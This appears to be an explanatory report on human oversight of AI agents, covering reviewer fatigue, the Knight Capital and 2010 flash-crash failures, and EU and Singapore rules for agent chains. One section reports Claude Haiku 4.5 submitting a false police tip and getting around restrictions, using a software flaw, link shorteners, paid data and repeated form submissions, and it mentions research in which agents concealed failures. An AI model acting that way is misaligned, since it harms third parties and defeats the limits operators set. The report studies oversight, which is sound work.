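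Some of their evidence relates only indirectly to the claim. It comes from research on students using chatbots and from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The people studied were producing work with AI, not supervising agents, and brain connectivity is not a direct measure of skill. The evidence about agents includes interviews with developers, a personal blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. It shows that some people find the work numbing, but it doesn't measure whether they have become worse at it.

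Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could spread. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, developers may end up with agents that write confident summaries and play down the difficult parts, which makes the next reviewer less careful. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not shown it happening.

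Some of the proposed measures are design changes. A reviewer might have to write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, so she doesn't have to approve each fragment. Other measures are up to the employer, including breaks, shared shifts and regular practice at the task without AI. The support for these ideas comes from quite different fields.

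| Measure | Main support that Mitchell and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Moving people between tasks | Research from the 1990s on how people monitor automated systems |
| Checking whether people override less as they tire | A 2017 study of clinicians who received repeated computer alerts |
| Checking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same | Experiments on people making decisions with AI advice |
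| Comparing an agent's summary with its raw log | Research in which agents concealed failures |
| Checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | None yet, as this is a new proposal |

The older research still matters because people's attention has not changed since the 1990s. It is less useful for deciding how long a shift should be or how many agents one person should review, because both depend on the work.

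An employer can measure some of this itself by planting known mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries". Suppose the laboratory plants 20 mistakes in a month's analyses, and a reviewer catches 12 of them, or 60%, along with 6 that nobody planted. If she catches genuine mistakes at the same rate, there were about 10 in total and she missed about 4. If planted mistakes are easier to spot than genuine ones, the laboratory will underestimate how many she missed. Somebody also has to remove every planted mistake before anyone uses the results.

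Missed canaries can show that a reviewer needs a break, different work or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking these misses is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to hunt for planted mistakes and hide their tiredness. The employer would do better to use the results to set workloads, not to appraise reviewers.

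People may also adapt without all this help, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. That is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it.

### When checking costs more than it saves

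The strongest objection to these measures is that they can remove the reason for using agents. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to do an analysis herself. Writing instructions for an agent takes 15 minutes, and reconstructing its method from logs afterwards takes two and a half hours. She saves only 15 minutes. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Mitchell and colleagues write that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

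The laboratory team faced a similar problem with instructions. Some prompts gave the agent only the goal, the data and the kind of output wanted, while others also supplied intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent only had to assemble it. A supervisor who only wants a correct analysis needn't worry about that, but still has to think of every detail and write it down. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but used more tokens, which made it more expensive to run.

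Checking everything lightly and a few things thoroughly saves most of the time. For ten analyses, the researcher would need 30 hours by hand and 27.5 hours with an agent and full reviews. If she instead spends a minute checking a plot of each and fully reviews two at random, the total falls to 7 hours and 40 minutes. But if one analysis contains a shortcut that the plot doesn't show, she has only a 20% chance of fully reviewing it.

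That may be good enough when she is exploring data and will repeat anything interesting, but for a result she intends to publish, she should do the full review or run the analysis herself. The objection is therefore right about work where an error would be serious and a proper check takes as long as the task. In those cases, an agent offers little benefit to someone who has to answer for the outcome.

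### A false tip that nobody noticed

Some failures can escape even a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

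Claude was told not to buy anything, open accounts, log in, give personal details or send anything destructive, but its instructions didn't forbid submitting a form, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the police would have had the same false lead to follow either way.

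Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes this and other cases. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

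Search Engine Journal reports that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An instruction like this works only if the agent can tell which step is last, while software that blocks every submission doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

No single employee could have watched for all of this. In an earlier investigation, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four incidents in which models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading those transcripts at one per minute would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. Only an organisation can run such a search, and its managers have to decide what the software should look for and who will follow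 up on the results.

It also has to keep changing what it searches for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have caught the false tip, because that test was supposed to use live websites. Somebody had to realise that filling in an ordinary form could do harm, and then look for cases.

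The police criticized the company, which had the power to change the whole process. The engineer who set up the test would have been easy to blame as its "owner". She could perhaps have written a better rule about forms, but she couldn't have read every transcript or built a company-wide monitoring system by herself. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic told the police it had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

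The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". On the day Anthropic published its report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. But Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, so faster reporting could have saved at most nine days.

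## Automated trading and responsibility fixed in advance

Anthropic took 72 days to find one false tip, but a firm whose trading software goes wrong may have only minutes to stop it, and nobody can read the orders as they go out. Regulators have therefore made firms decide beforehand how much their programs may trade, who can stop them and who is responsible for the result.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

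Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to update one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

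The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, and Knight never retested it.

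In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The engineers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, and they reused the setting that had once switched it on. They installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but the technician missed one server, where the setting still started Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

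Starting at about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's software registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

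Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and showed positions without their limits. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If those positions had all grown steadily in that account, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

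Technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which was a natural thing to try, but Power Peg was still on those servers, and new orders now started it there too. Like the players in Parakh and Feigh's naval game, the technicians could see the losses but corrected the wrong thing. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

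Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Limits before the trade

Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers that connect to an exchange or give others access to one. Knight's case was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

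*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to block bad orders before they reach the market. One kind of limit rejects single orders or short bursts of orders that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. Another caps the total exposure of each customer and of the broker. The marketplace seller would need both kinds. If she only forbade discounts above $20, her agents could still give away $20 five hundred times in a night, or $10,000. A $300 daily limit on total discounts would stop them after 15 discounts of that size.

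The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of its limits, so it can't rely on a customer to restrain the customer's own program. It may assign certain legal checks to another registered broker that knows the end customer better, but it stays responsible for those checks. By the same standard, the seller's daily limit should be set in the payment system, where her agents can't edit it.

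Finally, the broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake.

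The wording mattered less than the reviews behind it. Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It had a good opportunity to ask in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that mistake but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The signature identified who had to answer for the controls, but did not ensure that anyone examined the right ones.

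The Market Access Rule is still in use. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, continues to find firms with unreasonable limits or no record of why their limits are reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing some other trading rules, including one that stops trades at a worse price than another exchange displays. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) describes the proposed changes to the Market Access Rule as "conforming", meaning they would update its references to those other rules.

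### The power to cancel everything

European rules are more detailed. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, interprets them. The briefing is not binding, but the regulations behind it are. Firms have to limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person stepping in. The limit on repetition is aimed at the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses.

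ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns the trader, who can carry on, preferably after typing the order again. A trader can't override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. Only a review that includes the risk and compliance staff can change the limit. For the seller, a soft block could warn at a 15% discount, and a hard block could prevent sales below cost.

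ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing, so the rules apply even when a person approves each order. Firms remain fully responsible for software they buy, and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's agreement. They must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA warns that many small changes can add up to a material one.

Every firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. The chapter of the regulation that contains this requirement, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the firm can use several switches and procedures rather than a single button for all its systems, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all the orders.

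The American rule has no such explicit requirement, although the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its router. Cancelling orders also can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had cancelled its open orders after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything it had already bought, and the router would have kept sending new orders until someone disconnected it.

### When no firm is in charge

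These duties fall on individual firms, which makes sense when one firm's program fails. But on 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes because many firms' programs reacted to one another.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by investigators from the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

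Limiting the program to a fixed share of the volume restrains its sales only when the market is quiet, because it sells more as volume rises. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, began passing the same contracts back and forth. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the investigators' term for this, "hot-potato" trading. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by reselling to each other, it sells 18,000, although no more investors want to keep the contracts. In the actual crash, the price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

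Other programs spread the fall to the share market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that arbitrage firms, which profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares. Individual shares then had their own liquidity crisis, with too few willing buyers.

The original seller chose a poor way to handle the sale. But no one directed the whole sequence, and better limits at each firm might not have prevented it. A high-frequency trader that buys and resells within seconds never holds much, so it can stay within its exposure limit while adding to the frantic trading. A firm that saw the danger could have switched off its own programs, but that would not have stopped other firms' programs and might have removed one of the few remaining buyers.

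An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's system automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. A price movement alone triggered the pause, so the exchange didn't need to know who had caused the fall or whether anyone had broken a rule.

Connected markets may keep falling when one is paused, so American exchanges can also halt trading in all shares at once if a main index drops far enough in a day. The fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger that halt. According to *Surveilling for Disorderly Trading* (2018), EU trading venues must have ways to manage volatility and be able to suspend a member. Halts also stop people who have good reasons to trade, and some traders may rush to sell before one begins. They don't settle who should answer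 for the losses.

### Too little responsibility or too much

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally answer for a machine because they could foresee and control what it would do. If a machine learns from experience and acts in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, blaming either seems unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself.

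Knight's router doesn't fit this argument, because it didn't learn and engineers could have predicted its behaviour by testing it. Knight is a better example of the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision, he argued, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. At Knight, someone moved the counting step in 2005, someone missed a server, several people ignored e-mails, and managers had not required a second check, so each can blame the others. The Market Access Rule avoids this problem by making the firm responsible whichever employee made the mistake.

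Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He and three colleagues apply this idea to agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). They argue that holding one person more responsible need not reduce anyone else's responsibility. If an agent harms a buyer, the seller and the agent's developer may each owe the buyer a full explanation.

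This works because being answerable is treated as separate from being to blame. An answerable person owes the people affected an account of her reasons. She is to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor show that, although it was wrong, she couldn't reasonably have known. Kiener calls the duty "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, and she had no such chance if she couldn't foresee the harm. Kiener replies that she had an earlier chance, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The seller may not have foreseen a particular misread discount, but she knew that her agents might underprice something.

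Kiener's reply is convincing for people who could take precautions, but weaker for an employee like Priya, who "owned" the advertising agent but had little power over it. Calling her strictly answerable could put her in a moral crumple zone and supply a philosophical justification for doing so. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may restrict what a supervisor can decide, but leave the problem outside their theory. They also leave open who should pay when a buyer is owed a refund as well as an explanation.

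### Deciding beforehand what agents may do

Baum and colleagues think much of a supervisor's responsibility lies in what she decides before the agents start. Approving every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and a review of overall results may come too late, so she should write what they call a "normative agenda". It contains the agents' purposes, the limits of their authority, the values they should weigh when the rules don't decide a case, and the conditions under which they must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she compares what the agents did with the agenda and revises it.

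The values make this broader than a trading limit. In the paper's main example, an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of the people turned down are students, who tend to ask at short notice. No limit on single refusals would catch this. She notices only when she looks at the whole week, and may then realise she never wrote down that supervising students comes first.

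For this to work, the agents' software must let her state reasons and exceptions as well as rigid rules, let her follow what the agents did over time, and apply her revisions promptly. If it can't, Baum and colleagues would postpone using agents for high-risk work, and they think the evidence so far suggests that current systems fall short.

When something goes wrong, they ask which stage failed. Their four cases would look like this for the seller:

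| What happened | Who answers |
|---|---|
| She set sensible limits and checked the logs, but an agent revealed a buyer's address in a way nobody had foreseen | The seller, without blame |
| She never set a minimum price, or never read the logs | The seller, and she may deserve blame |
| She set a minimum price, but the software didn't enforce it | The provider, and possibly the seller too |
| Her agents and another seller's agents settled on a harmful deal together | Not yet covered |

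The last row shows a serious omission, which Baum and colleagues acknowledge. Their account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. It doesn't yet cover agents that negotiate jointly, several people who share the supervision, or institutions that act as supervisor. In their view, several people could in practice write an agenda together, but it is difficult to work out who answers for what. They only name possible directions, such as distributed agendas and inspection in layers.

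The theory therefore doesn't cover the 2010 crash or, strictly, Knight, because Knight was a company. The seller's overnight loss is a borderline case. She belongs in the second row because she was the only supervisor and should have set a minimum price. But the damage grew as her agents responded to one another, and the theory is of little use in explaining who is responsible for that part.

Writing an agenda can also become a formality. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which documents and inspection records make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is. Knight's written procedures, regular reviews and signed certificate would not have stopped the router.

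### Where trading is a poor guide

A trading program can only buy, sell, change an order or cancel it, and software can check the price and quantity every time. An AI agent may write to a customer, edit a file or fill in a form, and no numerical limit can separate a fair reply from a misleading one. The fly laboratory could set a margin for the average speed, but the agent got a result within it using the wrong method.

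Trading limits also use a common unit, so Knight could have added up its exposure across 154 stocks in dollars. The seller can add up her agents' discounts and refunds the same way, but she can't add up a broken promise, a leaked address and an insulted customer. She can still copy the trading rules wherever her agents' work passes through a narrow channel, such as payments or price changes. For messages, she has to rely on written values, checks of samples and the rule that agents refer doubtful cases to her.

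Trading regulators know which firms have access to a market and can fine them or order changes. Even so, the 2010 crash spread from futures, which the CFTC regulates, to shares, which the SEC regulates. AI agents work across many industries, often for people who hold no licence that a regulator could revoke. Even finance still lacks specific rules for these agents. The EU's trading rules don't mention AI, and trading algorithms are currently outside the high-risk category of the EU AI Act. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns brokers that agents may exceed the authority their users intended and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a human and how to restrict what agents do, but lets the firms set the limits.

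There is also no exchange through which all agents' actions pass. The operator of the seller's marketplace could copy the futures exchange and freeze any product whose price halves within ten minutes. That would have interrupted a price war between the seller's agents and a competitor's, whoever started it, but only on that marketplace. If the agents were also selling through her own website and by e-mail, they could continue the price war there.

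## Human oversight rules applied to chains of agents

Trading regulators can set numerical limits because a trading program does only a few things. The European Union's AI Act covers products as different as hiring software and medical devices, so Article 14, its rule on human oversight, lists what a person must be able to do and leaves most of the design to companies. Lawmakers agreed on Article 14 before AI agents were in wide use, and it doesn't mention agents that hand work to one another.

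### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws already regulate (Annex I of the Act). Others are used in sensitive areas such as education or justice (Annex III). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents that screen CVs and rank candidates in the Annex III group. Coding and customer-service agents normally fall outside both groups, and so would the marketplace seller's pricing agent, regardless of how much money it lost her.

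*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU approved an amendment in June 2026 that delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The oversight rule now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Employers who use hiring agents before then still have to follow the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions software makes about people without human involvement.

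### Five agents and one ranking

Suppose the company that runs the seller's marketplace wants to hire three bookkeepers and receives 400 applications. A lead agent passes them through four other agents. The first turns each CV into a table of jobs and dates. The second rejects anyone with no bookkeeping experience in the past five years. The third checks certificates with the bookkeepers' professional body, and the fourth interviews the remaining applicants in writing. The lead agent combines the results into a ranking, which is all the recruiter sees.

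Twenty-four applicants list their current job with no end date, such as "Bookkeeper, 2016–". The CV agent takes this to mean the job ended in 2016. The experience agent therefore rejects all 24, along with 120 people who do lack the experience. Amina, one of the 24, has ten years' experience and ranks 312th. The recruiter opens the top 20 files, finds three good bookkeepers and is satisfied.

The system takes six minutes to read the CVs and check experience, and it e-mails the rejections at once. The interviews take two days, so Amina receives her rejection two days before the recruiter sees any result.

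### What the recruiter can really do

The European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. That includes the six minutes in which the agents rejected Amina, when the recruiter had nothing to look at. A product that shows the recruiter only the ranking would be hard to defend under this requirement, although the article doesn't define "effectively".

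Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Reading the top 20 files is a decent way for the employer to avoid its main worry, hiring a bad bookkeeper, but the people whose rights are at risk are near the bottom of the list. If most of those who write open dates come from one country, the error could amount to discrimination. Any vendor could foresee that a busy recruiter will read only the top of a ranking.

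The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider is whoever develops the system or has it developed under their own name. It must build in the necessary oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer, here the employer, to carry out. If the employer buys the whole chain, the vendor has this duty. If the employer combines five agents from different suppliers, it may become the provider of the combination and have to design the oversight. The employer may not realise this.

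The fourth paragraph lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Understand and monitor.** She must understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to spot anomalies. She could read a description of all five agents and learn nothing about open dates, unless a supplier had tested for them. Good results elsewhere may not reassure her much. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which agents ran a vending machine. With better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", the system did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

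She can't monitor the chain from its ranking, because a wrong rejection looks the same as a right one. A random sample of rejected files would help her find errors that affect many people. Reading 20 of the 144 takes an hour at three minutes each and has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 24 misread CVs. Sampling is a poor way to protect one person from a rare mistake, though. If Amina's CV were the only one misread, the sample would have a 14% chance of including it.

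**Awareness of automation bias.** Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A training session could make the recruiter aware of it, but she would still open Amina's file knowing that the system had ranked it 312th. The product could have her assess some CVs before it shows their ranks, much as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for other kinds of review.

**Interpreting the output.** Amina's rank could mean that she interviewed badly, had no certificate or never got an interview. The explanation "no bookkeeping experience since 2016" would be clearer, but alone it would only give the recruiter a convincing reason to reject her. The recruiter could see the mistake if the explanation appeared next to the CV line it came from.

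**Disregard, override or reverse the output.** If somebody tells the recruiter about Amina, she can move Amina to the top in seconds, but the other 23 people affected stay where they were. To correct the error, she has to fix the CV agent's tables and put all 24 through the remaining steps, which adds two days of interviews. She can apologise for the rejections, but someone may have accepted another job by then. She can also ignore the ranking and read all 400 CVs, if her employer gives her the 20 hours this takes.

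**Intervene or stop.** The article asks for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Stopping only the lead agent might leave the interview agent writing to people. For this chain, a safe state would mean that no new messages go out, nobody gets a rejection, and applicants in the middle of an interview hear about the delay. Even a button that safely stopped every agent wouldn't have helped Amina, because the recruiter had only six minutes to press it and nothing on her screen to prompt her. Holding every rejection for a day would be more useful.

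The last paragraph of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No other part of the article requires a person to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A hiring system only has to make intervention possible. A separate article requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a recruiter with all three might never open Amina's file.

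### One system or five

How much the recruiter is entitled to see may depend on whether the chain counts as one system. If it does, its output is the ranking, and the vendor could treat the table of dates as an internal detail that nobody needs to interpret or override. If each agent counts as a separate system, each one's output matters. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act regulates AI systems by what they do, regardless of architecture, which favours counting the chain as one. But the duty to enable monitoring covers the system's operation as well as its output, and nobody can find this anomaly by looking only at the last step. The better reading is probably that the recruiter must be able to see any step that can reject someone. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents that would settle this.

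Showing her every intermediate result would not work, because the chain produces 1,312 of them: 400 tables, 400 decisions about experience, 256 certificate checks and 256 interviews. At a minute each, checking them would take her almost 22 hours, two hours longer than reading the CVs herself. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They are right if oversight means checking each step. But Article 14 requires proportionate measures, and the sample and the hold on rejections would add an hour's work and a day's delay.

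It is also unclear how to prove that oversight works. European standards bodies are turning the Act's requirements into technical specifications, but the one on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. Until it is ready, vendors must judge for themselves what "effectively" means. A vendor could at least plant some misread CVs and count how many a recruiter finds in her usual time, using the method Mitchell and colleagues propose for checking reviewers.

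Reading the manual more strictly would also help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public papers, technical documents and similar material about agents, rated a control as "present" only if there was explicit evidence of its function and enough detail to recognise its role. It rated a control as "partial" if the mechanism was visible but its function was vague. By that standard, the hiring system's stop button is only partial if the manual doesn't specify which of the five agents it stops.

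Nannini and colleagues are harsher on high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They think these agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If the CV agent adjusted itself to recruiters' past choices, the description the recruiter had studied would go out of date, and she might have no way of knowing. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the hiring chain, the inventory would include a rejection e-mail to 144 people, which would give whoever compiled it reason to ask who checks the rejections before they are sent.

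### Passing authority down the chain

The recruiter also needs to know what each agent may do on her behalf. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the most practical advice on this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 as guidance for companies that use agents. It published an expanded version in May.

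IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity, which a central system issues and ties to the person, department or other agent overseeing it. The company should record the capacity in which the agent acts, such as on behalf of a particular employee. The agent's authority should cover only what the task needs and expire afterwards. As a rule of thumb, it should never exceed the authority of the person who granted it. IMDA also thinks agents generally shouldn't be able to transfer their authority. The central system would therefore issue each of the other agents a narrower permission, rather than have the lead agent lend them its password.

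In the hiring chain, the recruiter can read applications and staff salaries. She gives the lead agent access to the applications for this vacancy until it closes. The CV agent can open the CVs and write tables, and the experience agent can read only the tables. The certificate agent can send a name and certificate number to the professional body. The interview agent can write only to the 256 remaining applicants. If it creates a translation agent for someone who answers in Polish, that agent gets access only to that conversation. Each permission fits inside the one above it, unlike in the coding teams that Osmani describes, where new agents start with the lead agent's settings.

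IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems have difficulty with agents that create other agents or that act for several people with different permissions.

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do outside its job. They would not have helped Amina, because the CV agent misread her dates while doing exactly what it had permission to do. Agents can also pass on information that another agent isn't allowed to look up. The experience agent can't open CVs, but if the CV agent adds "aged 58" to a note, the experience agent still learns the applicant's age. IMDA suggests making agents communicate in a fixed format instead of free text, and limiting the memory they share. A table with columns only for jobs and dates would leave out the applicant's age, although the experience agent could still estimate it from a first job in 1986.

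### When the chain leaves the company

So far, the company could change any agent in the chain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much governance the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs all the agents. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept shared rules, but none can control the whole system. In "open environments", agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

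A hiring chain can include all three. The company runs the CV and experience agents itself and could fix the date problem right away. The professional body might use its own agent to answer certificate requests under an agreement, so the company would have to ask that body to correct a fault. Some applicants will have their own agents answer the interview questions, and the company can do little about that except change the interview.

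Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends that when agents work across organisations or delegate to other agents, whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates them, should keep coherent oversight of the whole chain. Its companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Companies can relax these requirements as agents prove reliable. Developers build the means of oversight, and deployers choose which to use.

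This choice makes sense because the lead agent's operator is best placed to connect a table that one agent wrote with a rejection that another sent. But it is not always clear who the operator is. If the employer rents the lead agent, the vendor runs the software while the employer sets its goals. If the professional body also has a lead agent, the chain has two coordinating layers. The operator of the first can see that a certificate check failed but has no power to correct the body's records.

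IMDA's framework divides duties by role and keeps the deploying organisation accountable. The organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. For outside suppliers, IMDA recommends clear contracts, disclosure of what the agents can do, and features such as logs of their actions. If a supplier can't provide these, the organisation should consider another one or give the agent less to do.

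| | Article 14 | IMDA | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, from December 2027 for hiring systems | Guidance | Guidance |
| Who provides the means of oversight | The provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | Product teams and suppliers | Developers |
| Who chooses the points where people decide | Not specified | The deploying organisation | The deployer |
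| Who watches a chain that crosses organisations | Not specified | The deploying organisation, through its contracts | The operator of the coordinating layer |

The two Singapore documents are compatible if accountability to the applicant is separate from the job of tracing what happened. Suppose the professional body's agent wrongly reports that an applicant's certificate has expired. The employer rejected the applicant, so it should deal with her complaint and correct the decision rather than send her to an organisation whose agent she didn't know was involved. The vendor that runs the lead agent should be able to show the employer where the error came from, and the employer may then have a claim against the body. This works only if the contracts give the employer access to the records. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that duties to disclose information are enough when so many organisations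 share the work. The companion report describes ways of assigning responsibility for agents' failures as still at an early stage.

Inside the company, IMDA's scheme is fairer to the recruiter than a rule that mentions only an overseer. In one IMDA case study, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. The project owner is accountable for the decision to use agents, a risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system monitors it, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Under this arrangement, the bookkeeping chain's builders would have to explain why they had never tested an open date, and the recruiter would be accountable only for her own review.

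### Where to put the human decision

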